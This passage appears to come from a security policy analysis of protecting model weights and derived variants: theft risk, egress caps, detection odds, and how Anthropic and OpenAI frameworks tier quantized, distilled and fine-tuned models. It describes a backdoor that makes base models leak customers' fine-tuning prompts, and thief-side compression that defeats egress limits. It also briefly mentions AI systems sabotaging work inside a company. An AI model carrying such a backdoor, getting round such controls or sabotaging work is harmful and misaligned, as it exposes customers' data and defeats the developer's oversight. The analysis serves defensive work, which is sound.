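Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) measured the leakage in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on legal cases, health-related text and company emails, then tried to extract names and other personal details. Their attacks recovered up to ten times as many personal details as earlier methods. They also tried differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can influence the weights, usually by adding noise during training. Applying it to individual sentences reduced the leakage, but about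 3% of the personal details still leaked. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so the rates for a frontier model could be higher or lower.

The developer of a base model can also make such leaks much worse. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained base models to respond to a special instruction by repeating prompts from their training data. They then fine-tuned the models on new data, as a customer would. By querying the finished models, without access to their weights, they extracted 76.3% of 5,000 fine-tuning prompts word for word, and up to 94.9% under more favourable conditions. A customer fine-tuning someone else's model therefore has to trust that model's developer, even if the developer never sees the data.

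A thief who has the weights can go further than a user of the customer's product. With both the base and the adapter, the thief can run any piece of text through the model with the adapter switched on and then off, and calculate

S = log p_tuned − log p_base

where p_tuned and p_base are the probabilities that the tuned and original models give to the text. A famous quotation is likely under both models, so S is near zero. If the base gives a sentence from an internal memo a probability of one in a billion and the tuned model gives it one in a hundred, S is about 16, which strongly suggests that the memo or something like it was in the training data. The thief can use this to check guesses about a customer's records or to sort real fragments from invented ones in the model's output.

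### Two owners

The developer wants to protect the base model, while the customer wants to protect its data and the skill it has added to the model. The files a thief takes determine what each of them loses.

| Stolen files | Developer's loss | Customers' loss |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter for a closed base | The dimensions of some layers | Clues about one customer's data, but no working model |
| One adapter for an open-weight base | None | One specialised model and possibly some of its data |
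| The shared closed base | The whole parent | None, if the adapters are elsewhere |
| The shared closed base and 1,000 adapters | The whole parent | 1,000 specialised models and possibly some of their data |
| One merged copy of a closed base | Nearly everything in the parent | One specialised model and possibly some of its data |

The developer and the customer can agree to store the base model and the adapter separately. A private adapter keeps a customer's contribution apart from other customers' as well as a private copy of the whole model does, provided that the serving software never mixes up the adapters. Customers may find a full copy reassuring, but adapters leave the developer with far fewer files to guard. A provider should store adapters and the base model under different access rights, so that one break-in doesn't expose both.

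The interests of customers and model developers conflict over inspection. Microsoft promises its Foundry customers that OpenAI can't see their prompts, answers or training data. This protects trade secrets and patient records, but it also keeps OpenAI from checking the data for signs that a customer is teaching its model something dangerous. Microsoft partly makes up for this by testing tuned models for harmful responses and logging only whether each one may be deployed. Such a test can catch a model that has become willing to give harmful answers, but not necessarily one that has become more capable.

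Developers and customers also disagree about how long the base model should exist. A developer reduces its exposure by retiring old models and erasing their weights, while a customer that has built a product on a tuned model wants it to keep working. OpenAI is closing its self-serve tuning platform, and existing active customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Models they have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying base. Microsoft, by contrast, offers to run tuned models after their base is retired and has extended GPT-4o tuning for current customers. Each extension keeps a full copy of the base on a server to support a few gigabytes of customer weights.

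## How more and smaller files change the risk of theft

Each site that stores a serving build, a student model or a retired base that customers still use gives attackers another place to try. Most of these files are smaller than the parent model, so a thief who gets in needs less time to copy them. A developer can estimate both effects with simple arithmetic, although the inputs are uncertain.

### More places to break into

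Let p be the chance that someone breaks into one location and takes the model there within a year. The chance that the location gets through the year safely is 1 − p. If a developer has n locations, and a break-in at one makes a break-in at another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all of them get through is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one theft is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p, the chance of theft at each location, is 1%, the chance of at least one theft is 18% for 20 locations and 63% for 100. To bring the overall chance for 20 locations down to 1%, the developer would have to cut p at each one by a factor of 20, to about 0.05%.

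The 1% is only an illustration, because there is no good record from which to estimate p. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. RAND's one or two cases were leaks. A few years without a known theft is weak evidence of safety. If ten companies had each held valuable weights for three years, a yearly risk of 9.5% per company would still leave a 5% chance that none of them suffered a theft. Some victims may also never notice a theft, or may not disclose it.

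The n in the formula counts sites that an attacker could break into separately, so it can be much smaller than the number of files. Adding a 4-bit build to a machine that already holds the 8-bit build adds almost nothing to the risk, but a first deployment on another company's cloud adds a good deal. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for disguising how weights are laid out in a chip's memory, explains why serving is the main source of new sites. Training mostly runs on uniform, purpose-built clusters under tight control, whereas serving must spread across rented chips, shared data centres and different regions. The files at serving sites also stay the same through millions of requests, so an attacker who needs months to get into one can expect to find the same model there.

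### Shared failures and weak sites

Real locations are not independent. They often depend on the same staff accounts, the same software and the same suppliers, and one mistake can open all of them. To allow for this, let c be the yearly chance of a failure that opens every site at once, and q the chance of a failure at one particular site:

P = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − q)^n

If each site has a 0.5% risk of theft from a failure shared by all sites and a 0.5% risk from failures of its own, its total risk is about 1%. The risk of at least one theft is then 10% for 20 sites and 40% for 100, compared with 18% and 63% if the sites' risks were fully independent. If the whole risk came from shared failures, it would stay at 1% however many sites the developer added.

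The simple formula therefore overstates the chance of a theft, but shared failures make each theft worse. An intruder who exploits a shared failure reaches the parent, its builds and every customer's adapter at once. Twenty stolen copies of a dangerous model endanger the public about as much as one does, but the harm to customers grows with each adapter taken.

The formula also treats every site as equally secure. Suppose 19 sites have a yearly risk of 0.1% each and the twentieth, a hastily built deployment in a new region, has a risk of 5%. Assuming independence again, the total is 6.8%. Perfect security at the 19 good sites would only reduce this to 5%, whereas bringing the weak one up to their standard would reduce it to 2%. An attacker who can compare sites will also tend to choose the weak one, which raises its risk further.

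The weakest site determines the risk only if its files are as valuable as those at the other sites. Quantized builds of a dangerous parent model are that valuable because they keep nearly all of its abilities. A site can have weaker security without endangering the parent if it holds only adapters for a closed base model, or a distilled student that clearly falls short of the danger threshold. Developers therefore have good reason to decide which files belong in the protected set before spending money on sites.

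Developers that sell through other companies' clouds also depend on those companies' security. Anthropic requires its partners to match its own controls, including audit logs, penetration tests and safeguards against insiders. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it first applied to Claude Opus 4, are meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not nation-state attackers or sophisticated insiders. A site with a 1% yearly risk of theft by criminals might therefore have a much higher risk of theft by a hostile state.

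### How egress limits use size

An egress limit caps how fast data may leave the computers that hold the weights. Anthropic announced preliminary egress limits in May 2025 and described them in its ASL-3 report as more experimental than the other main measures, most of which were established practice at security-conscious companies.

A cap on outgoing traffic is meant to turn the size of the weights into an advantage for the defender. A thief can send out a stolen password in an instant, but a 2-terabyte model takes much longer. If the cap is low enough, the security team has time to notice the unusual traffic and block it, even when the attacker has otherwise taken over much of the network. Anthropic expected to reach that point over time, which implies that its limits weren't yet so low. The work also required engineers to find out which data were leaving the company's systems and how,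 and this had already made intrusions easier to detect.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about such caps. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought they wouldn't work and would severely hamper legitimate use. Which side is right depends largely on the file and on what the machine does.

If a thief can use the whole cap, the time needed to copy a file is

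t = 8 × S / R

where S is the size of the file in bytes and R is the cap in bits per second. At a hypothetical cap of 100 megabits per second, the 2-terabyte example parent takes 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. A 4-bit build takes 11 hours, a 25-gigabyte student 33 minutes and an 8-gigabyte adapter 11 minutes. A security team has a fair chance of stopping a transfer that lasts two days. In 33 minutes, the engineer on call may only just have opened the alert.

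### How low a limit can go

A developer can lower the cap until it starts to hold up legitimate traffic. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user of a text service receives ten pages a day, or 240,000 bits. At that rate, a million users need an average of 2.8 megabits per second, which is far below 100 megabits per second, although the developer would have to allow for busier hours.

Images and speech need much more bandwidth than text. With one image per user per day, average traffic rises to 142 megabits per second, and with half an hour of speech each, it rises to 2.8 gigabits. At that rate, an attacker could copy out the whole parent model in 95 minutes. Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating the machines that run the language model from those that send finished images and sound to users. The strict cap for text could then still apply to the language model's weights.

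Compressing the text would allow a lower cap. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) asked a model for a succinct rewrite of its answer, then encoded the rewrite using a second language model that predicts each token. Likely tokens take very few bits, and the receiver recovers the rewrite by running the same predictor. The result was about 3% of the original size. At that ratio, the text service for a million users would need about 84 kilobits per second.

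| File | Size | 100 megabits per second | 2.8 megabits per second (plain text) | 84 kilobits per second (compressed text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent at 16 bits | 2 TB | 44 hours | 66 days | 6 years |
| 4-bit build | 500 GB | 11 hours | 17 days | 18 months |
| Distilled student | 25 GB | 33 minutes | 20 hours | 28 days |
| Adapter | 8 GB | 11 minutes | 6 hours | 9 days |

Compression at this level requires extra computing for every answer, and users get a shorter restatement of what the model first wrote. Rinberg and colleagues also tested a more extreme scheme, in which a small model asks a large one ten yes-or-no questions and only the ten answers have to cross the boundary. They tried it on school mathematics problems that Claude Haiku had got wrong and the larger Claude Opus had solved. Haiku solved 23% of them with Opus's ten answers, so those answers are not yet a substitute for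 the large model's full answer. It solved 19% when it answered its own questions, so most of the improvement came from a second attempt.

For research servers, RAND suggests a far stricter cap, for example 400 kilobytes per hour. At that rate, the 25-gigabyte student would take about seven years to copy and the adapter more than two. Such a cap protects even small files, and researchers can work under it because they mostly need measurements and short outputs.

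A cap on total output would not work on the machines that answer users. For SL4, RAND suggests that a protected site's total yearly output should not exceed about 5% of the size of the weights, or 100 gigabytes for a 2-terabyte parent model. A text service for a million users sends out about 11 terabytes a year, which is more than 300 gigabytes even when compressed to 3% of its original size. RAND acknowledged that setting this threshold needs more research. With these figures, a commercial service would have to exceed the cap or divide its users among many sites, which would increase the number of places where the weights could be stolen.

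A percentage cap on outbound data also has to be based on the size of the smallest dangerous file. If a site holds the parent and the 25-gigabyte student, an allowance of 100 gigabytes a year is enough for four copies of the student. Five percent of the student's size is 1.25 gigabytes a year, which would serve only about 114 of the text users above. RAND's SL5 benchmark has the same weakness, because it lets up to 50 gigabytes a month leave an isolated network, enough for two copies of the student. The main protection there is the rule that several people must review and approve whatever leaves.

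### Moving the developer's own files

An egress limit also slows the developer's own transfers of weights. Suppose the example company sends each of its six serving builds, three at 8 bits and three at 4, to ten sites. The builds total 4.5 terabytes, so the company must move 45 terabytes for each new version of the model. At 100 megabits per second, this would take six weeks. The company could raise the limit for these transfers, but large flows of weights would then become normal traffic, and a theft would be harder to spot.

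Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in their draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, propose putting every system with direct access to the most sensitive weights inside a "weight enclave", which must be in a single building and have a physical limit on its outgoing bandwidth. Any transfer above the limit must go on encrypted physical media. They concede that this might make training one model across several sites infeasible, and list the problem as an open question.

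Under the rule, every build in a family of variants would have to be delivered to every site on encrypted drives. That would be inconvenient, but it would leave the cap intact and discourage engineers from making builds that few customers need.

### Detection has to use the time

A slow theft can still succeed if nobody is watching. If the defender has a chance d of noticing the theft on any given day, and the copying takes T days, Brown and colleagues put the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed at

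(1 − d)^T

In their own estimates, they assumed that d, the daily chance of detection, is 0.1%, reasoning that attackers would adjust their activity to keep it low. At that rate, even a 66-day theft of the parent through the 2.8-megabit cap would succeed 94% of the time, so the cap would achieve very little. If d were 5%, the same theft would succeed only 3% of the time, the 17-day theft of a 4-bit build about 43% of the time, and the 20-hour theft of the student 96% of the time.

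These percentages depend on invented values of d, and the model is crude because it gives the defender the same chance every day, whereas a thief who sends more data is easier to notice, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge. But the comparison between files holds for any constant d. Better monitoring greatly improves the defender's chances with large files but hardly changes them with small ones, because a small file is stolen before monitoring has had much time to work.

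### Compression by thieves

The sizes in the table assume that the thief copies the files as they are. A developer has to keep its serving builds fast, which limits how far it can compress them. A thief can compress the weights much further, accept the damage, and then repair the model by training it on ordinary text. Brown and colleagues tested this on two of Alibaba's Qwen2 models. The table compares their results with those of AQLM, an existing compression method designed for models that have to run efficiently. The test is MMLU, on which guessing scores about 25%.

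| Model and bits per weight | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU after compression and retraining | MMLU with AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, original | none | 56.5 | not applicable |
| 2.03 bits | 8 times | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| 1.15 bits | 14 times | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| 0.58 bits | 28 times | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B, original | none | 70.5 | not applicable |
| 3.01 bits | 5 times | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| 2.26 bits | 7 times | 61.2 | 60.3 |
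| About 1.5 bits | 11 times | 48.5 | 34.0 |

The paper's main claim is that thieves could compress models 16 to 100 times with minimal trade-offs. The smaller model came close to the lower figure, losing 1.6 points when compressed 14 times. The larger model did not come close, losing 22 points, almost half of its margin over guessing, at about 1.5 bits per weight. At 2.26 and 3.01 bits, the new method was not meaningfully better than AQLM.

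The comparison between the two models isn't quite fair, because Brown and colleagues retrained the smaller one on a billion tokens and the larger one on only 50 million. More training might have restored more of the larger model's score, but they didn't test this.

The upper end of the claim has less support because it rests on an estimate for Llama-3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. Brown and colleagues estimated that they could compress it by a factor of 160, to 0.1 bits per weight, because the average difference between the original and reconstructed weights stayed small. They didn't have the resources to fully evaluate what the compressed model could do. A small average error is weak evidence that a model still works, since 3-bit builds of the same model can do well or badly on hard mathematics depending on where the rounding errors fall. The researchers also found signs, based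 on weight error, that larger models compress more easily, which would be bad for frontier developers, but they haven't confirmed this by testing what the compressed models can do.

Even the best result may make theft look more practical than it is. Nobody tested these models on long programming or hacking tasks, where performance drops first when compression goes too far. The smaller model also became worse at predicting ordinary text. At 1.15 bits, its average loss rose from 3.28 to 3.69, so it typically gave the correct next token about a third less probability than the original did. The thief also has to compress the model on the victim's machines, where the extra computing may attract attention, and then needs hardware to retrain a very large model. States and well-funded companies could manage this, but a lone hacker probably could not.

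The measured results still support RAND's advice to treat a model as at least ten times smaller than it is. A 100-fold reduction makes sense as a stress test, but a developer's plans shouldn't assume that thieves can already shrink a model that much and keep it working.

Compression also removes most of the size difference between a parent and its quantized builds. The example parent takes up about 144 gigabytes at 1.15 bits per weight, and so does the file a thief gets by compressing the 4-bit build. Copying out either file would take a little over three hours at 100 megabits per second, or just under five days at 2.8 megabits. At the slower speed, with a 5% daily chance of detection, compressing the parent raises the thief's chance of copying all of it undetected from 3% to 78%. This assumes that compression would degrade a model with 1 trillion weights no more than one with 1.5 billion,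 which nobody has shown. Even so, a developer can't safely rely on the 16-bit file's size to make it harder to steal than its builds.

Brown and colleagues also tried to make a model harder to compress by fine-tuning it with an extra penalty that makes its weights look more random, but this raised the cost of compressing it by only 3% to 10%. Their other two defences could not replace a cap either. One keeps rearranging the weights without changing the model's answers, and they found a way around it. The other is a watermark, which helps only after a theft.

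### What egress limits cannot protect

Egress limits are most useful for full-sized models and their quantized builds, on machines that send out only text and have someone watching the traffic. Even there, the developer should base the limit on the size of a heavily compressed copy.

Limits on outbound network traffic do little to protect a dangerous 25-gigabyte student model that serves the public, because any limit that allows normal customer traffic would also let the file out. They are even less useful for protecting passwords or the keys that decrypt stored weights. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) concludes that checking a server's answers against a trusted copy of the model can slow the theft of bulk weights but can't stop small secrets from leaving. Network limits also can't stop an insider from carrying the weights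 out on a drive.

For a small dangerous model, the developer has to rely on keeping intruders off the machines, which means using fewer sites and giving fewer people access to them. This conflicts with the model's purpose, which is to run cheaply in many places.

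## How company safety frameworks sort derived models

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI company lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the safeguards it will apply to models that have them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI released version 2 of its own in April 2025. The frameworks are voluntary, but laws in California, New York and the European Union build on them, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research institute GovAI.

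Companies wrote these policies mainly to decide when a new, stronger model needs more protection. A variant is usually weaker than its parent, so it seldom triggers a new test. Its security then depends on the framework's default assumptions.

### Inheritance or measurement

A framework can use one of two default rules. Under the inheritance rule, a variant keeps its parent's tier until tests justify a lower one. Under the measurement rule, a variant's tier depends on its own measured capability. Both rules put a thoroughly tested variant in the same tier. If a variant is untested or badly tested, inheritance keeps it under strict security, while measurement leaves it with whatever security the company gives its ordinary models.

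Inheritance costs money. Say the example company has nine files: the parent, a helpful-only version, six serving builds and one distilled student. All nine start with the parent's security, including the student. The company can pay to test a file in the hope of moving it to a lower tier. On average this is worthwhile if

q × C > T

where C is the extra cost of strict security over the file's life, q is the chance that the tests will clear the file, and T is the cost of the tests. Take C as $2 million and T as $300,000. For a 4-bit build of a dangerous parent, q might be 2%, which gives an expected saving of $40,000, so the tests aren't worth running. For a student with a 70% chance of being harmless, the expected saving is $1.4 million. These inputs are invented, but they show why inheritance needs fewer tests than it might seem to. A sensible company would test its students and leave its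 quantized builds where they are.

The rule that a variant inherits its parent's tier fails when the variant is more dangerous than the parent, as OpenAI's biology-trained version of gpt-oss was. If the parent is below the danger threshold, the inherited tier may be too low. A mistake in the parent's tier also carries over to every variant made from that parent.

Measuring each file separately requires far more testing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set a target of about a month for one comprehensive assessment and the decision that follows. At that pace, testing nine files one after another would take about nine months, and the company might have replaced the model by then.

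The greater danger is a test that misses something, because a thief needs only one dangerous file with weak security. If the parent, the helpful-only version and the six builds are all dangerous, and each test has an independent 5% chance of missing this, the chance that at least one gets weak security is 1 − 0.95^8, or 34%. Errors are probably shared across tests of nearly identical builds, which lowers the chance of any miss but means that one flaw in the method could misclassify all eight. The developer also saves money each time a result comes out low, so it has little incentive to keep looking.

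### Anthropic's safety levels

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each level had a Deployment Standard against misuse of the product and a Security Standard against theft of the weights. ASL-2 security had to stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 security had to protect the weights against most attackers, and ASL-4 security would have to withstand attacks by states.

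A model moved up a level when it reached a capability threshold. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. A model that reached it required both the ASL-3 Security Standard and the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. Another threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic, which required only the Security Standard.

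Anthropic ran a comprehensive assessment only when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had assessed. A model met this bar if effective compute had risen fourfold or if six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated since the last assessment. Effective compute expresses better performance as the extra training computation that would have produced it. Models below the bar needed no further testing, and most quantized and distilled variants would be below it.

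The policy still required Anthropic to show that a model was sufficiently far below the thresholds before storing or deploying it under ASL-2. If Anthropic couldn't show this, it had to act as though the model had crossed them. The effect is close to having variants inherit ASL-3 from their parent model, although the testing rules don't mention quantized or distilled versions. The requirement would also apply to a stored variant that no customer ever uses.

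Anthropic relied on a safety margin to cover fine-tuned versions. Its assessments assumed that thieves might take the weights, so it tested models without their safety training and gave them at least basic fine-tuning. It also left room for the possibility that, in the following months, someone might push a model over a threshold by using Anthropic's fine-tuning service or by training a stolen copy. A good test of the base model would then cover its fine-tuned versions in advance. Anthropic admitted that the size of these future gains is very hard to estimate, and it considered only techniques available to a moderately resourced group, although a state with a stolen model could do more.

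### What ASL-3 protects, and against whom

In its May 2025 report on ASL-3, Anthropic defined the protected asset as model weights, "the trained numerical parameters that embody our AI's intelligence and capabilities". The definition does not mention quantized, distilled or fine-tuned variants, but each is a set of weights and fits the wording. Anthropic worried that a thief could get the long, unmonitored help that making a weapon requires, and these variants could also provide it.

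The "sophisticated" insiders whom ASL-3 excludes are those who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access. The definition depends on permissions, not skill, so an ordinary engineer on the serving team would qualify. Anthropic also excludes state programmes that target it specifically and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. States remain in scope when they use broad, untargeted attacks. Anthropic excluded the strongest groups because it expected further testing to confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase their ability to do harm.

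That reason depends on what the model can do, so it needs rechecking as models improve. A state with its own weapons scientists may gain little from a model that helps science graduates but much from one that can replace a leading specialist.

### Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and later small models

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could no longer rule out that the model needed ASL-3, though it had not determined that it did. Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on test tasks related to weapons, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic reserved the right to return it to ASL-2 if further evaluation showed that ASL-2 was enough.

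Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 but not to the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Opus 4 had performed much better on virus acquisition tasks, had behaved more worryingly in sessions with expert testers, and was better at using tools. Sonnet 4's gains were more modest and did not approach the thresholds. Anthropic based the split on each model's own results, as the measurement rule requires, regardless of any training the two models shared.

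Anthropic published an inventory of its models in its first Risk Report, in February 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less capable than Claude Opus 4.6 but still capable enough to need ASL-3, while Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three main commercial models, did not. In nine months, the dividing line for ASL-3 had moved from between Opus and Sonnet to between Sonnet and Haiku, because the models improved while the capability threshold stayed roughly the same. A company that had written "Sonnet models are ASL-2" into its storage rules in 2025 would have left a model that needed ASL-3 under ASL-2 security in 2026.

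The same inventory shows how Anthropic treated files that it had not tested individually.

| Group of models | Capability, according to Anthropic | Alignment testing |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned by customers or Anthropic, with Haiku 4.5 as the strongest base | Presumably similar to the base | Not evaluated |
| Claude Gov, trained to refuse less in national security work, with Sonnet 4.5 as the strongest base | Presumably similar to the base | The Sonnet 4.5 version was roughly in line with the ordinary one; others unknown |
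| Internal models for research, producing training data or scoring answers | Varies, but none above Opus 4.6 | The most relevant one has its own discussion |
| Small models for narrow tasks, such as detecting misuse | Much lower than the main commercial models | Not evaluated |

"Presumably similar" is the inheritance rule, adopted without a test. It is a reasonable guess for most customers' adapters. The damage from a wrong guess was also limited, because the strongest base in the general fine-tuning group, Haiku 4.5, didn't need ASL-3. An adapter would have had to add a great deal of skill to make it as dangerous as Opus 4.6. Claude Gov had a stronger base and fewer refusals, and Anthropic did not monitor its use. Instead, access was restricted: the model ran on Amazon's classified clouds, and every user needed at least a Secret clearance.

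The inventory does not list serving builds. Anthropic appears to treat all builds of Opus 4.6 as one model, which is correct for security as long as the ASL-3 controls apply to every build.

### From fixed levels to arguments

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February, and the current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July. Anthropic still uses ASL-2 and ASL-3 to describe the protection that existing models have. For future capabilities, it found lists of required controls too rigid, so the policy instead specifies the argument a developer should be able to make about its models.

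The policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The table lists the parts that relate to stolen weights.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that theft won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
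| Replaces the rare experts needed to develop new ones | At least ASL-3 protections, covering more kinds of use | The same argument for well-funded teams, probably requiring security around RAND's SL4 |
| Automates the work of large research teams | Ambitious security research projects, and logs of all critical development work | The same argument for groups backed by leading states, and for insiders with the highest access |

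An argument of this kind could suit variants better than a list of controls. A developer can complete a list for its flagship model and forget the 4-bit build, but it can't honestly argue that theft won't lead to catastrophe if a thief could get the same abilities from a less protected file. For the two higher capabilities, the recommendations also explicitly mention stolen or modified weights, so the argument has to cover what a thief could do to a model after taking it.

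Anthropic sets out its arguments in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report must cover the capabilities and safeguards of every publicly deployed model. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together, provided it justifies each grouping. One analysis could therefore cover a parent and its quantized builds, on the grounds that the builds are the same weights slightly rounded. A student would need separate evidence. But the policy does not define "similar", so a student could be grouped, on a weak justification, with whichever models had the more convenient tier.

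The reports may also omit some internal files. They must cover an internal model only if it poses risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those in an earlier report. A helpful-only copy of a released model has the same skills as the released version, so it wouldn't meet this condition, even though it would be the most convenient file for a weapons maker to steal. Anthropic can include such models voluntarily, and its February report included a separate alignment assessment of a version of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals.

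Anthropic must also publish an analysis between reports when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. A small model distilled from the flagship would not trigger this requirement, however dangerous it was compared with the previous year's models.

Anthropic must obtain an external review only when a report covers models that have reached the automated research threshold and is missing important information because of redactions, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, requests one. Otherwise, nobody outside the company has to ask which files a group contains.

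### OpenAI's rules for derived models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed in a Safeguards Report. One of its examples is "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". According to a footnote, models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from one below the "High" threshold "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly.

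This rule lets variants inherit the classification of a harmless parent. It is sound for quantization, since rounding almost never adds ability, but for fine-tuning it depends on someone noticing the increase. If the High threshold is 60 points on some test and a parent scores 50, three rounds of fine-tuning that add 4 points each bring the score to 62, though no increase looks significant compared with the version before. Anthropic's 2025 policy addressed this by treating six months of accumulated improvements as a reason to test again. OpenAI's section on testing scope has no such time-based trigger, although the company promises to reassess its evaluations as methods for drawing out a model's abilities improve.

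The footnote doesn't cover variants of a parent that has reached High. Under the general rule, a student that could plausibly be High itself needs either a new assessment or an existing Safeguards Report that addresses its risks. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to keep the student under its parent's security while it determines whether the student is High. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, decides whether the framework applies.

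A change in how OpenAI offers a model can also trigger a new assessment. The framework's examples include releasing the weights and allowing customers to fine-tune the model, if either makes the existing reports out of date. Assessing a model before allowing fine-tuning is much more practical than assessing each customer's adapter afterwards.

OpenAI tests versions that almost never refuse, but it adjusts the tests to the access it expects attackers to have. For example, it would fine-tune a model during testing if it intended to release the weights. Someone who steals a closed model's weights can fine-tune it too, so tests without fine-tuning could understate the capabilities a thief would get. This would matter most for a distilled model just below the threshold.

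The framework sets thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. When a model reaches High, OpenAI requires security controls that meet its High standard during development. If the model's High abilities are in weapons or cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misuse before release. An unreleased helpful-only version or student model that reaches High therefore needs the security controls immediately. When a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

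### The policies compared

| | Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived models named in the testing rules | Fine-tuned | None, but similar models can share an analysis | Distilled, fine-tuned and quantized |
| Main trigger for new analysis | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of improvements | A release significantly more capable than all models already analysed, plus regular reports | A plausible chance of crossing a threshold that no Safeguards Report covers |
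| Fine-tuning during tests | Always, at a basic level | Not specified | If OpenAI plans to release the weights |
| Security above the first weapons threshold | ASL-3 | ASL-3 or better | High standard |
| Security for an untested variant of a dangerous parent | ASL-3, unless Anthropic can show that less is enough | Depends on how Anthropic groups it | Not stated |

The last row matters most for theft, and Anthropic's 2025 policy is clearest on it. OpenAI's text is clearest on which kinds of derived model it means. Neither company has published a rule that does both, such as one stating that every quantized, distilled or fine-tuned version of an ASL-3 or High model keeps that tier until a named test clears it.

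Both companies also leave room to weaken safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to confirm the release rigorously, acknowledge the change publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. Anthropic requires its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve any Risk Report in which reasoning about competitors plays a major role. The issue is likely to come up first with small distilled models, because freely available models overtake them sooner than they overtake a flagship.

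### Narrowed and missed commitments

Anthropic has narrowed its security commitments several times and published a reason each time. In October 2024 it removed a commitment to defend ASL-2 models against distillation attacks. It said that distillation remained a concern for more capable models, but that models under ASL-2 had not reached potentially harmful capabilities. This reasoning is consistent, since copying a harmless model spreads no dangerous ability, but it depends on every ASL-2 classification being right and does not account for the developer's commercial secrets.

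The exclusion of insiders has been more contentious. Before May 2025, ASL-3 excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That month, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and first applied ASL-3 to a model. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) calls the wider exclusion a minor revision to a footnote. It argued that the weapons danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a prompting method that reliably defeats the safeguards) than from theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights. For automated research, it argued that the danger comes mostly from AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't depend on theft.

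The argument about jailbreaks assumes that the thief keeps the stolen file private. If an insider published it, everyone would have access to the model without its safeguards, and Anthropic couldn't fix this the way it can fix a jailbreak. The argument is weakest for a small distilled model above the danger threshold, because thousands of people could run it at home.

It is also unclear how far the exclusion applies to staff at the cloud companies that host Claude. Some of them may be able to request access to machines that process the weights, and some of these companies compete with Anthropic. Read literally, the definition excludes all these people. On a narrower reading, it excludes only those with authorised access to the weights, and ASL-3 must still stop a data-centre worker who can only reach the machines. Each new site that hosts a serving build widens the difference between the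 two readings.

The February 2026 rewrite removed a broader promise. According to GovAI, Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Under version 2.2, it would have deleted a model's weights as a last resort if it couldn't secure them. The current policy commits it to delay only when it has a significant lead over its competitors, or when all the competitors with highly capable models have strong safety measures and Anthropic has yet to match them. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and adds that it remains free to pause in other cases and would strongly consider doing so. This is a serious argument about the race to build stronger models, but it is less convincing for variants, because a company could lock down an existing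 4-bit build or delete an unused student model without falling behind.

Anthropic has also reported failures to follow its own rules. Its review of the policy's first year found that one round of evaluations had finished three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Late tests matter little, but the measurement rule fails when tests are weak, and a model that scores just under a threshold could get the wrong tier.

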